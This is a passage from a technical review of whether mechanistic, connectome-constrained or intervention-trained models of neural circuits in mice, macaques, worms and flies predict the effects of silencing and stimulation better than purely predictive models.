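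Sourmpis and colleagues did not train the networks on silenced trials, but they chose the strength of the simulated light at which their own model best reproduced the recorded licking. This gives the constrained network some advantage, which could matter when the gap is only 5 points. A stricter test would set the strength separately for each network, using a few of the silenced areas, and then compare predictions for the others.

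Licking was also the only thing Sourmpis and colleagues could check. When a reviewer suggested reporting how well predicted and recorded neural activity correlated during silencing, they replied that this was impossible because the silencing and the neural recordings came from different sessions. Many patterns of neural activity can lead to the same lick, so the network could have predicted the behaviour correctly while getting the neural activity wrong.

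### Three areas with underestimated effects

The constrained network correctly predicted the effects of silencing the primary touch area for the whiskers, the motor area for the tongue and jaw, and an area involved in planning licks. But it underestimated the effects of silencing the other three: the secondary touch area and the primary and secondary motor areas for the whiskers.

One of these errors is particularly important because the network may have replaced a real step between touch and licking with a shortcut. Esmaeili and colleagues concluded that the secondary whisker motor area probably links sensing a touch to planning a lick. Its response to the whisker stimulus grew faster and stronger with training, and it was the first area whose activity differed between trials with and without a lick. The network could easily bypass this step, because every simulated neuron can receive the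 stimulus directly and excitatory neurons can connect to any area.

Differences between real and simulated light may also contribute. Li and colleagues found that silencing spreads about a millimetre through cortex, farther than the light, because neurons near the edge lose the input that normally keeps them active. Silencing one area in a mouse may therefore partly silence its neighbours, whereas the simulated light acts on only one area. Activity can also rebound above its normal level when the light goes off. Sourmpis and colleagues reduced the current gradually in most of their simulations to avoid this.

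### Rules that fit the intervention

Dale's law and local inhibition may have helped mainly because the light acts on inhibitory neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues similarly say that biological rules help when they describe how the perturbation interacts with the circuit, provided that they do not make the network too hard to train. In the small example, setting both E and I to zero would give an input of zero under all three rules, so even the wrong rules would predict the result correctly. The generic network's failure could thus come partly from simulating the light through cell types that the network does not enforce.

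Liu, Sacks and Golub (2025) had some success without Dale's law in *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations*. Their model gives each brain region its own recurrent network, and the regions exchange messages computed from their predicted firing rates. The model also infers inputs from unrecorded regions, but a penalty discourages the use of these inputs when a message from a recorded region would explain the activity. They fitted the model to recordings of undisturbed activity in five regions of the mouse brain. They then predicted the effect of silencing the lick-planning area with light by deleting all of that area's outgoing messages.

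The model correctly predicted which regions would change most. The parts of the thalamus with strong connections to the silenced area changed most, a region of the midbrain changed least, and two other regions fell in between. Unlike the test by Sourmpis and colleagues, this one measured neural activity during silencing. But ranking four regions roughly correctly is not very demanding, and anyone who knew the anatomy might have guessed which would change most. Liu and colleagues also did not run a rival model on this test, so it does not show that their design was necessary.

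Their simulations do support adding some structure. In one simulation, a first region sent a signal to a second, which added it up over time to reach a decision. Models with more flexible messages reproduced the activity just as well, but wrongly included messages from the second region back to the first. Tying messages to firing rates removed this error. Here too, restricting the model improved its causal account without improving its fit, although the restriction did not involve cell types.

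### A similar test in a rat

Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) come closest to an independent replication in *Disentangling the Roles of Distinct Cell Classes with Cell-Type Dynamical Systems*. They modelled 109 neurons from one rat, which listened to clicks on its left and right and chose the side with more. The neurons came from a frontal area and from the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. The researchers summarised the population's activity with a few hidden variables that follow linear equations, rather than simulating every neuron. In the constrained version, excitatory and inhibitory neurons have separate hidden variables, and their effects on one another must be positive if excitatory and negative if inhibitory. They compared this version with a standard linear model that kept the two regions separate but ignored cell types.

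Earlier experiments had shown that silencing the frontal area biases a rat's choices only in the second half of a trial, while silencing the striatum biases them in both halves. The constrained model reproduced this pattern after training on undisturbed trials alone. The standard model predicted only a small bias from silencing the striatum in either half.

This agrees with Sourmpis and colleagues about cell types, in another species and with a much simpler model. However, the constrained model also fitted ordinary trials better than its rival, so ordinary fit would have been a good guide here, although it was misleading in the simulated circuits.

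The evidence is also limited to four conditions. Jha and colleagues did not try to match the size of the effects, and the model's biases were several times larger than the rats'. The standard model has no cell types, so they had to silence a random half of its hidden variables in each region, a cruder intervention than the one they applied to the constrained model. Local inhibition is also not a universal rule. All the neurons they modelled in the striatum were inhibitory, and they let these influence the frontal area because the striatum affects it through several intermediate steps. A rule that helps in cortex could therefore be wrong elsewhere.

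### Smaller perturbations and perturbed training data

Switching off a whole area is a blunt test, and Sourmpis and colleagues propose finer ones. Let Y be the total jaw movement in a trial and u_i the current into neuron i. A small extra current Δu_i into each of a few neurons should change the movement by about

ΔY ≈ Σ (dY/du_i) · Δu_i

The slopes dY/du_i are quick to calculate in a fitted network, whereas measuring each one in an animal would take dozens of trials. In simulations, stimulating the 20 neurons with the highest slopes increased jaw movement, and stimulating the 20 with the lowest reduced it. But these simulations used a constrained network in place of a mouse. The slopes have yet to be tested in a real mouse, which would be a much harder test than predicting the effect of silencing an area.

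A reviewer suggested that some of these rules might matter less if the training data included perturbed trials. A generic network could then learn the light's effect from the data, and might even predict the effect of stimulating neurons not stimulated in the training data. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that such trials would probably improve predictions, but they had too few for each area to train and test a network reliably. They also wanted to know whether biological rules help a network predict an intervention it has never encountered, so they kept all perturbed trials out of the training data. They argue that even a model trained on perturbations should be tested on some interventions absent from its training data.

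## Models fitted to brain stimulation data

Sourmpis and colleagues had too few perturbed trials to tell whether a network trained on stimulation data still needs biological rules. Other researchers have trained models on such data. Their results suggest that stimulation data contain information that no choice of model can replace, but that the form of a model affects how much data it needs and how well it predicts new kinds of stimulation.

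### The missing gain

The first section gave a simplified version of the equation that García Alanis and colleagues use for a brain's response to stimulation. With noise included, it reads

dx = f(x) · dt + b · u · dt + noise

Here x is the state of the brain, u is the strength of the stimulation, and b is the gain, which measures how strongly this brain responds to stimulation. In passive recordings u is zero, so b has no effect on the data and cannot be estimated from them, even with a longer recording or a larger network.

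In their simulation, the state moves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys:

f(x) = −x³ + c · x + d

The number c sets how deep and far apart the valleys are, and d makes one deeper than the other. If c is 1 and d is 0, the valleys lie at −1 and 1. Leaving noise aside, a steady input pushes the state out of the left valley only if b · u is more than about 0.385. The gains in the simulation range from 0.6 to 1.45, which gives very different thresholds:

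| Gain b | Input needed to leave the left valley |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 1.45 | 0.27 |

An input of 0.4 would therefore switch one system but not the other, although nobody could distinguish the two using passive recordings. García Alanis and colleagues are thinking of psychiatric treatment, where the two valleys might represent illness and recovery.

If f is already known, a single measurement under stimulation can be enough to find b. At the bottom of a valley f is zero, so when u is 1 the state initially changes at rate b. Without such a measurement, a researcher could try to guess b from a pattern in other people, such as a lower b in those with deeper valleys, but someone would first have had to stimulate those people to discover the pattern.

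Passive recordings also contain few of the states between the valleys. This problem is less fundamental, because a long enough recording would include some spontaneous crossings.

### Sixty systems for training and twenty for testing

García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical networks on 60 simulated systems, one on passive trajectories and the other on trajectories with random pulses. Each network computes the rate of change of x from x, u and three numbers describing the particular system. For each of 20 new systems, they froze the network's weights and fitted only the three numbers, using between 2 and 100 measurements. About half of these measurements came from periods of stimulation, so both networks received stimulation data from the new system. The networks differed in whether their frozen weights already reflected how an input acts.

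They also fitted a cubic equation of the correct form to each new system from scratch. They then tested all three models on a pulse stronger than any in the calibration data, though within the range used in pretraining.

With two to five measurements, the network pretrained on stimulation best predicted how the system moves under an input and responds to the pulse. With two or three measurements, it recovered two valleys in 18 of the 20 systems, while the cubic equation did so in none. But by eight measurements, the cubic equation was more accurate at predicting movement under an input, and its error approached zero with more measurements. The passively pretrained network remained poor at predicting the effects of inputs. Letting all its weights adapt helped, but when measurements were few, it was still less accurate than the network pretrained on stimulation.

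The pulses could have helped just by driving the systems into rarely visited states. To check this, García Alanis and colleagues trained one network on those states with the input set to zero, and another on varied inputs applied only in states that occur passively. With two measurements, the average error in predicted movement was 3.12 for the first network and 1.61 for the second. Learning how inputs act therefore mattered more than covering more states, although a network trained on both did best.

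A model can also get the outcome right for the wrong reason. After 20 measurements, the passively pretrained network correctly predicted that the test pulse would switch one of the new systems. But the movement it predicted hardly changed with the input, and it predicted a substantial probability of switching even for pulses too weak to cause a switch.

García Alanis and colleagues used no brain data. Their systems have one variable, which they observed without measurement error, and they gave the networks exact rates of change instead of noisy estimates. Passive pretraining was also partly bound to fail, because the passive trajectories could not contain information about b. The more informative result is that experience with other systems reduced the stimulation data needed from a new one. A correct equation soon made that experience unnecessary, but nobody has one for a human brain.

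### Foundation models of human recordings

This matters for foundation models, the large networks that researchers now train on human recordings and adapt to many tasks. REVE was trained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG to fill in hidden stretches of the signal. BrainLM does much the same with fMRI, while Brain-JEPA predicts an internal summary of the missing part rather than the signal itself. According to García Alanis and colleagues, researchers mostly judge such models by how well they reconstruct or forecast signals and classify people or conditions. A model can do well on all of these measures even if it contains no information about the gain.

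Passive recordings can still help predict the effects of stimulation. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues used resting activity to predict which sites in macaque prefrontal cortex would change most after a pulse. García Alanis and colleagues cite another study in which resting connectivity explained some of the differences in how strongly regions responded. But both results concern relative effects within a brain. If one person's gain is twice another's, the same regions may respond most in both, while the right dose differs by a factor of two.

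Many recordings made without brain stimulation still include inputs, such as sounds, tasks or drugs, whose timing and dose are known. A model trained on fMRI during a task can learn the gain for pictures on a screen, but this doesn't determine the gain for current from an electrode.

### Cutting a variable off from its past

So far the state x was directly visible. In real recordings, researchers usually have to infer it, often with a state-space model. This has three parts:

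1. A few hidden variables, x, summarise the activity of many neurons.
2. A rule, g, turns their present values into their next values, with some noise.
3. A function, h, turns the hidden variables into the recorded signals, again with noise.

Even unlimited passive data do not uniquely determine the hidden variables. If the true variables are x₁ and x₂, a model that uses their sum and difference can fit the recordings equally well, once g and h are adjusted to match.

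Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, use stimulation to remove this ambiguity. Their model can be written as

next x = m · g(x) + B · u + noise

The matrix B, fitted from the data, determines which hidden variables each stimulation channel affects. For each hidden variable, m is 0 if the stimulation affects it and 1 otherwise. A stimulated variable therefore depends only on the stimulation and noise, not on its past.

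Suppose x₁ normally keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and a pulse contributes 3. A conventional model that adds the pulse to the ongoing activity gives a different prediction:

| x₁ before the pulse | Pulse added to activity | x₁ cut off from its past |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 3 |
| −2 | 1.2 | 3 |

The cut also rules out the model based on sums and differences. A pulse that sets x₁ leaves x₂ dependent on the past, so the sum and the difference still depend on the past, whereas a variable cut off by the stimulation would not. If, for every pair of hidden variables, some stimulation affects exactly one of the two, the data determine all the variables except for their order, scale and zero point. The model can then also predict the effects of combinations of stimulation that nobody has tried.

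*Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations* (Zweig, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves exact limits on how many interventions this takes for linear equations of the kind used above, and looser limits for nonlinear equations, although it applies its method to genes.

Nejatbakhsh and Wang compared their interventional model with a conventional state-space model. In simulations of motor cortex, two different mechanisms produced the same activity without stimulation, and the interventional model recovered the true hidden dynamics. It did better than the conventional model on two real data sets. One came from the lick-planning area of mice, where light stimulated selected groups of neurons while the animals held something in memory. The other came from macaque prefrontal cortex, stimulated through the recording electrodes.

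This is some evidence from real brains that favours a causal model over a conventional one. However, the score measured how well each model reproduced the recordings, and a model can score well even when its hidden dynamics are wrong. Nejatbakhsh and Wang also point out that stimulation data are not enough by themselves, because the model has to treat the stimulation as an intervention.

### Missing interventions and the wrong equations

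Nejatbakhsh and Wang assumed that the hidden variables follow linear equations, which cannot describe a system with two valleys. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, extend the theory to nonlinear equations. They distinguish two sources of error: training data without interventions, and a class of models that does not include the true system. Their simulation of a two-valley system shows both:

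| Model | Trained without stimulation | Trained with stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Both errors | Merges the two valleys into one |
| Nonlinear | Misses the movement between valleys | Recovers the true dynamics |

In this example, a model needs both the right equations and the right data. The same nonlinear model's accuracy on the hidden variables rose from near chance with no interventions to almost perfect with about 600.

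The variety of the pulses mattered as well as their number. For the same number of pulses, varying their strength helped most, irregular timing helped somewhat, and identical pulses at regular intervals gave the worst results. Ordinary reconstruction scores did not show these differences, because they stayed near their maximum even when the model had failed to recover the hidden variables. Predictions of the whole trial from only its starting state, which Tolle and colleagues call rollouts, were a better guide.

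They then compared the linear and nonlinear models on real recordings. The macaque data came from 14 sessions with one monkey, with 12 stimulation sites and about 685 trials each with and without stimulation. The nonlinear model's rollouts were clearly better on stimulated trials, but not on undisturbed ones. As in the silencing experiments, undisturbed activity was a poor basis for choosing between the models.

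The human data came from one patient with epilepsy, who had electrodes inside the skull. The patient received single electrical pulses at 50 sites, with recordings from 99 channels. Tolle and colleagues withheld one site from training and used its coordinates to estimate how stimulation there would affect the hidden variables. The nonlinear model's simulated responses had an average correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model.

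The withheld site was only 3.5 mm from a site used in training, and the test consisted of ten trials. The comparison of linear and nonlinear models does not show whether either would beat the obvious baseline of copying the average response from the neighbouring site. Tolle and colleagues call the test a proof of concept because their theory does not cover sites absent from training.

Both models were also trained on interventions, and both made stimulated variables independent of their past, so the human and macaque results are evidence about nonlinearity rather than a comparison of causal and purely predictive models.

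The method assumes that stimulating a neuron cuts off the influence of its past. This may be wrong for electrical stimulation, which could add to the neuron's activity without erasing that influence. In simulations, the method still worked to some extent when the cut was incomplete. Silencing neurons with light probably comes closer to meeting the assumption.

Nonlinear equations may not always be necessary. *A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics* describes an experiment that used light to inhibit each region of the mouse cortex in turn while recording the rest. The resulting map of influences differed substantially from a map of correlations, yet a linear model predicted the responses accurately. Perhaps this is because signals that average over many neurons are closer to linear.

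### Biophysics in the retina

A comparison in the macaque retina gives the clearest evidence that the form of the model matters even when every model is fitted to stimulation data. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues, 2026) models ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, to predict whether a cell will fire when three electrodes deliver current at once. Testing every combination can take hours, which is impractical for someone with a retinal implant.

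Their mechanistic model uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how a neuron produces a spike. It divides the cell into short segments, each of which obeys

C · dV/dt = stimulation current − current through ion channels + current from neighbouring segments

where V is the voltage across the membrane and C its capacity to store charge. Lotlikar and colleagues fitted the model to the shape of each cell's spikes across a grid of 512 electrodes, and to the smallest current at each single electrode that made the cell fire. These thresholds are intervention data, so the model is both mechanistic and intervention-trained. The test combinations, with several electrodes active together, were absent from its training data.

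Combinations are hard to predict because the currents from two electrodes may act separately or add together. Suppose either electrode alone makes the cell fire at a current of 1, and both now deliver 0.6. If they act on distant parts of the cell, neither reaches its threshold and the cell stays silent. If they act on the same part, the currents add up to 1.2 and the cell fires. The biophysical model can predict either result, depending on where the cell's axon runs.

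The rival was a small neural network, trained on responses to combined stimulation in other cells. Its inputs included the tested cell's spike measurements and single-electrode thresholds. Over 37 cells and about 320,000 pairs of cell and stimulus, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biophysical model, best version | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Biophysical model, all measurements used | 89.5% | 88.6% |
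| Neural network | 85.9% | 83.3% |
| Rule for distant electrodes | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Rule for adding currents | 84.9% | 81.1% |

The neural network was trained on combined stimulation and the biophysical model was not, yet the network barely improved on the rule for distant electrodes. This is good evidence that a mechanistic model can predict the effects of a new kind of stimulation better than a purely data-driven one. Part of the biophysical model's lead may come from reporting the best of several versions, but the version that used all the measurements was still 3.6 points ahead. Lotlikar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned network, with more training data, might narrow the gap.

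The biophysical model predicted well even though it reproduced some of its training measurements rather poorly, explaining between 37% and 76% of the variance in the main ones. Lotlikar and colleagues think this is because the response depends mainly on where the axon lies relative to the electrodes. They expect the errors in timing to matter more for pulses of other durations, which they did not test. The models treat each cell separately, so their success is not evidence about connections between neurons.

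### Learning from other sessions

Stimulation data are slow to collect, so it would help if a model could reuse data from other days and animals, as in the simulation of García Alanis and colleagues. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 sessions with two macaques. Pairs of light pulses stimulated neurons in the areas for touch and movement five times a second. The model used 20 milliseconds of activity before each pair to forecast the next 164 milliseconds across the recording grid.

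They pretrained on 20 sessions and tested on the other 20, repeating this with different random splits. During pretraining they rehearsed the adaptation to a new session: they fitted a few session-specific numbers to a small sample of trials, then adjusted the shared weights to improve forecasts on other trials. The comparison model trained only on the new session. The average share of variance explained late in that session was:

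| Calibration trials | Time to collect | New session only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3 minutes | 0.167 | 0.397 |
| 5,000 | about 17 minutes | 0.398 | 0.424 |

With 5,000 trials the difference was no longer significant. In the simulation, too, pretraining on stimulation helped most when calibration data were scarce.

Much of the gain with 1,000 trials came from avoiding failures. The model trained on a single session explained less than 5% of the variance in 16 of the 40 sessions, while the pretrained model fell below 5% in only one. The single-session model still did better in eight sessions. Pretraining without the rehearsal reached 0.345, so most of the improvement did not depend on rehearsal.

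Pretraining also carried over between the two animals. For monkey J, the score was 0.354 after pretraining on the other monkey and 0.373 after pretraining on other sessions with J. For monkey G, the two scores were almost identical. These results show that transfer between animals is possible, but two animals are too few to estimate how often it will work.

The shift in this study was to a new session or animal. Within each session, the stimulation sites and pulses stayed the same. In the equation for dx, u therefore has the same value during every pulse in a session, so the stimulated trials determine the sum f(x) + b · u but not the two terms separately. A model could forecast these trials perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of a pulse twice as strong. Bryan and colleagues note that a controller trained on these data would mainly decide when to stimulate, not how strongly.

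They trained both models on stimulation data, so the study does not measure what such data add to passive recordings. The same sessions could help to measure this, because they include ten-minute rest periods between stimulation blocks. Researchers could pretrain one model on the rest periods and an identical one on the stimulation blocks, calibrate both on a few stimulated trials from a new session, and compare their forecasts. This would repeat García Alanis and colleagues' central comparison in real brains.

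## Models built on the wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

Researchers have used electron microscopes to map the synapses between neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. These maps, called connectomes, let them look up connections that they would mostly have to infer or guess in a model of a mammal's brain. They can also activate chosen neurons with light and measure what follows, so they can test directly whether a model with the right connections predicts the effects of interventions better.

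A connectome resembles a structural causal model with the functions left out. For each neuron, it lists the other neurons that may appear in that neuron's equation and how many synapses each makes onto it. It does not show how strong these effects are or how the receiving neuron responds, and it often leaves the sign of the effects unclear. The model builder has to get this information from other sources, such as gene expression, recordings, or a task that the circuit performs.

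### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how neurons influence one another. In 113 worms, they used light to activate single neurons in the head, one every 30 seconds, while recording calcium signals, which rise with activity, from the others. This covered 23,433 ordered neuron pairs, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these (6%) met their strict criterion for an influence. An influence may pass through other neurons, and the shortest wired path between the two neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

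Neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons further apart in the wiring. But many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

Synapse counts describe only direct links, so Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network to include every indirect path. They took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But R² over all pairs was below zero, so even after the best rescaling the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The agreement improved but was still poor when they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections.

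One reason is that neurons also communicate outside synapses, by releasing molecules such as neuropeptides that drift to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this release. A smaller share of neuron pairs influenced each other, and the simulation agreed somewhat better with the measurements, though still poorly. In ordinary worms, stimulating a neuron called RID strongly activated three types of neuron that it has no synapses with. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs in which one neuron influenced the other in ordinary worms but reliably did not in mutants. A connectome therefore lacks some of the arrows in the true causal graph, and adjusting synaptic strengths cannot add them.

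Randi and colleagues then used the measured responses to predict how the neurons' activity correlates in unstimulated worms. These predictions were better than those from synapse counts or the simulation, so measurements under intervention generalised to undisturbed activity. The best result came from driving six neurons chosen to maximise the match, which gives the method some advantage. The comparison also left out a purely predictive model fitted to other undisturbed recordings, which might have done better.

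The added genes slowed the atlas's worms to a fifth of normal speed or less, and the researchers held them still during recording. The atlas also covers the stimulation of only one neuron at a time. The head has 188 neurons, which make 17,578 possible pairs. At one stimulation every 30 seconds and 40 minutes per worm, trying each pair once would take about 220 worms, and trying each combination of three would take more than 13,000. Mineault and colleagues gave a project to stimulate all the worm's neurons as an example of the causal approach, but it would still need a model to predict the effects of most combinations.

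### The same worm model with and without the wiring

To find out what the wiring contributes, one has to remove it and leave the rest of the model alone. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity*, did this with recordings of 170 neurons in 21 worms exposed to two odours and salt. Their model simulates the voltage of all 300 neurons and turns it into calcium signals. In one test they hid a left-right pair of neurons from the model completely and predicted its activity, repeating this for 107 pairs. In the other they fitted the model to 15 worms and predicted activity in the remaining six. The average correlations between predicted and recorded activity were:

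| Connections in the model | Neurons never recorded | New worms |
|---|---|---|
| From the connectome, strengths set by synapse counts | 0.32 | 0.474 |
| From the connectome, strengths fitted | 0.26 | 0.463 |
| Any, strengths fitted | 0.08 | 0.457 |
| Any, with the connectome's total number of synapses | −0.03 | 0.470 |

The wiring made hardly any difference in new worms, given the standard error of 0.006 for each figure in the last column. Nastl and Hardt likewise found, in clinical and social data, that knowing the causes gave no advantage in a new population. Mi and colleagues suspect that a model free to use any connection fitted the recordings equally well but with the wrong mechanism.

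Models constrained by the wiring diagram predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons much better than unconstrained models did. But if a model may connect an unrecorded neuron to anything, the recordings of other neurons do not determine what that neuron does, so the unconstrained models scored close to what one would expect from guessing. The result shows that the wiring contains information about activity, but it is little evidence of how the wiring compares with other sources, such as recordings of similar neurons.

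Neither test involved stimulation. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a linear model fitted to recordings made during light stimulation, in which one neuron can directly affect another only if the connectome has a synapse between them. The researchers activated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those of worms left out of the fitting. The model's match to the responses of individual neurons was 92% as good as the match between repeated measurements. Models with equally few connections in shuffled places did much worse. Adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve the model.

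This is good evidence that correct wiring helps to predict interventions, because the models with shuffled wiring had the same kind of training data and the same sparsity. However, the test used different animals from those in training but the same kind of intervention. A stricter test would leave every stimulation of certain neurons, in all the worms, out of the training data and predict their effects. A shuffled connectome is also a weak comparison, since it forces the model to use wrong connections. The extra connections did not help, but this does not show that a model free to learn its own connections would fail.

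The 92% seems to contradict the poor agreement that Randi and colleagues found, partly because it is measured against the reproducibility of the responses. Responses in the atlas varied from trial to trial in size, timing and even sign, so a model can come close to their reproducibility and still be far from perfect. The linear model may also have compensated for missing wireless links. It explains responses between unwired neurons by relays through other neurons, and a fitted relay can reproduce the effect of a peptide. Suppose neuron A raises C by 0.5 through a peptide, while the wiring runs from A to B to C but B has no effect on C. If A raises B by 0.1, a fitted strength of 5 from B to C gives the right response to stimulating A, but a large, false response to stimulating B. Whether this happens in the worm depends on how often the training data include stimulation of neurons like B.

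### A fly network that learned to detect motion

Researchers can also fill in what a connectome leaves out by training a model on a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) assembled the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways into a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type shared their properties, which left only 734 unknown values. The researchers found these by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any neural recordings.

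The researchers trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The networks also reproduced the fly's two known families of motion detectors, T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges.

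Lappalainen and colleagues then withheld parts of the wiring or skipped the training:

| Information available to the network | Bright or dark preference | Response to direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values instead of training | Accurate | Poor |
| Training, and which cells connect with which sign, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Selective, but often for the wrong direction |
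| Training, and only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor |

The signs of the connections mattered a lot, as they did in the mouse networks that obeyed Dale's law. The signs are enough for the preference for bright or dark, probably because each inhibitory synapse along a pathway reverses it. Detecting direction depends on the relative timing and strength of several inputs, and for this the network needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

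These comparisons show that the wiring contributes something the task does not. They do not show how the network would compare with a purely predictive one fitted to recordings, like the model of mouse visual cortex. As with the mouse model, the test used different kinds of stimuli from the training. The network learned from films, and the researchers tested it on flashes and moving edges, without silencing any neurons. Most of the correct predictions were of facts already in the literature, since the fly's motion pathway is among the best-studied circuits in neuroscience.

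### Switching fly neurons on and off

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested interventions in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their model covers about 127,000 neurons of the fly's central brain and is not trained. Every neuron follows the same rule: inputs raise or lower its voltage, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Synapse counts set the relative strengths of the connections, and each neuron's transmitter, as predicted by another program, determines whether its connections excite or inhibit. The only free parameter is how far a single synapse moves the voltage.

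When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for this movement fire in all simulations. After the researchers shuffled the connection weights, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model's response therefore depends on the actual wiring, not just on the size of the network or its mix of strong and weak connections.

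The main test used 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model, noted whether the motor neuron fired, and then activated the same type with light in real flies:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Motor neuron fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| Motor neuron stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The predictions were correct for 95% of the 106 types. Always predicting "no extension" would have been correct for 87%, because most types have no effect. It is more impressive that 10 of the 11 positive predictions were right, since only 14 types had an effect.

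The silencing tests were smaller but gave similar results. Silencing reduced flies' response to water for five of the six neuron types that the model required for that response. It made no difference for four of the five types that responded to water in the model but did not seem necessary. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% if the large activation test is excluded.

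Some of these predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong, and experiments confirmed both effects. In a circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. In the simulation only the first group strongly activated the cell, which one would not expect from the wiring diagram alone, and recordings from flies confirmed this difference. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the model let the second group activate the cell too, which suggests that these neurons normally block its effect, but this still needs testing in flies.

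The model's failures also have identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent one does nothing. One cell type makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron, so it had no effect in the simulation. Another type was important in flies but not in the model, and further experiments suggested that it works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

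Of all the models built on wiring diagrams, this one gives the clearest support for the idea that mechanistic structure helps to predict interventions, because the researchers did not fit it to any activity. But they did not test it against a strong rival. Shiu and colleagues used the shuffled weights only for the response to sugar, and nobody compared the model with one trained on recordings or on earlier activation experiments. Most of the predictions were also about whether a response would occur, not how large it would be. Randi and colleagues used their worm simulation to predict the size of every response, which is far harder, so the two results do not show that wiring matters more in flies than in worms.

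### One wiring diagram, several circuits

Even a complete and correct wiring diagram can be compatible with very different activity. The 50 motion networks of Lappalainen and colleagues had the same connections and were trained on the same task, but a cell type called T4c responded differently across them. In one group of networks it responded most strongly to upward motion, as it does in flies. In a second group it responded most strongly to downward motion, and in a third it responded to no direction in particular. The average task errors of the first two groups differed by less than 0.4%.

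The disagreement came from two types of input cell whose preferences for bright and dark were swapped. Keeping only the networks in which T4c preferred upward motion, as measured, also selected the right preferences for both input types.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of this problem. In the set-up Beiran described at a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), a "teacher" network stands for the brain, and a "student" network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. Training the student to do the teacher's task often left its activity different from the teacher's. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make the activity of the other neurons match as well, and the theory can identify which neurons are the most useful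 to record.

A toy circuit shows how this works. A stimulus of 10 drives neurons A and B, and each has one synapse of strength 1 onto an output neuron Y, so Y = A + B. The task requires Y to equal the stimulus. How strongly A and B respond to it is unknown:

| | A | B | Y | Y with A silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Circuit 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Both circuits have the same wiring and do the task perfectly, but they respond very differently to silencing A. Recording A alone is enough to tell them apart. The recording also gives the activity of B, because the activities of A and B must add up to 10.

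This repair works only if the synaptic strengths are known. If they are also unknown, and A and B always rise and fall together, recording every neuron is not enough to predict what silencing A would do. The same problem arises with the excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the mouse example.

Lappalainen and colleagues found in a simulation that sparse wiring reduces the ambiguity. They built networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same connections but unknown strengths. The typical correlation between a neuron and its copy was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies were also given noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. A network with fewer connections has fewer unknown strengths, so there are fewer ways for it to do the same task.

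A connectome alone is thus closer to a list of permitted causes than to a causal model. It rules out many direct effects (wrongly, where neurons signal through peptides), but it does not specify how large the effect of silencing a neuron would be. The review *Connectomes* similarly describes a connectome-based simulation as a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics, and not a twin of the living brain. Adding signs, strengths and a rule for each cell makes the connectome a full causal model, but an error in any of these additions can make its predictions fail. The fly brain model shows that crude additions can be good enough for coarse predictions.

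### Wiring as a starting guess

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes measuring the missing strengths to build an "effectome", a table of each neuron's direct effect on every other neuron. The method again uses random light stimulation as an instrumental variable, and it uses the connectome as a prior, a starting guess that the data can change.

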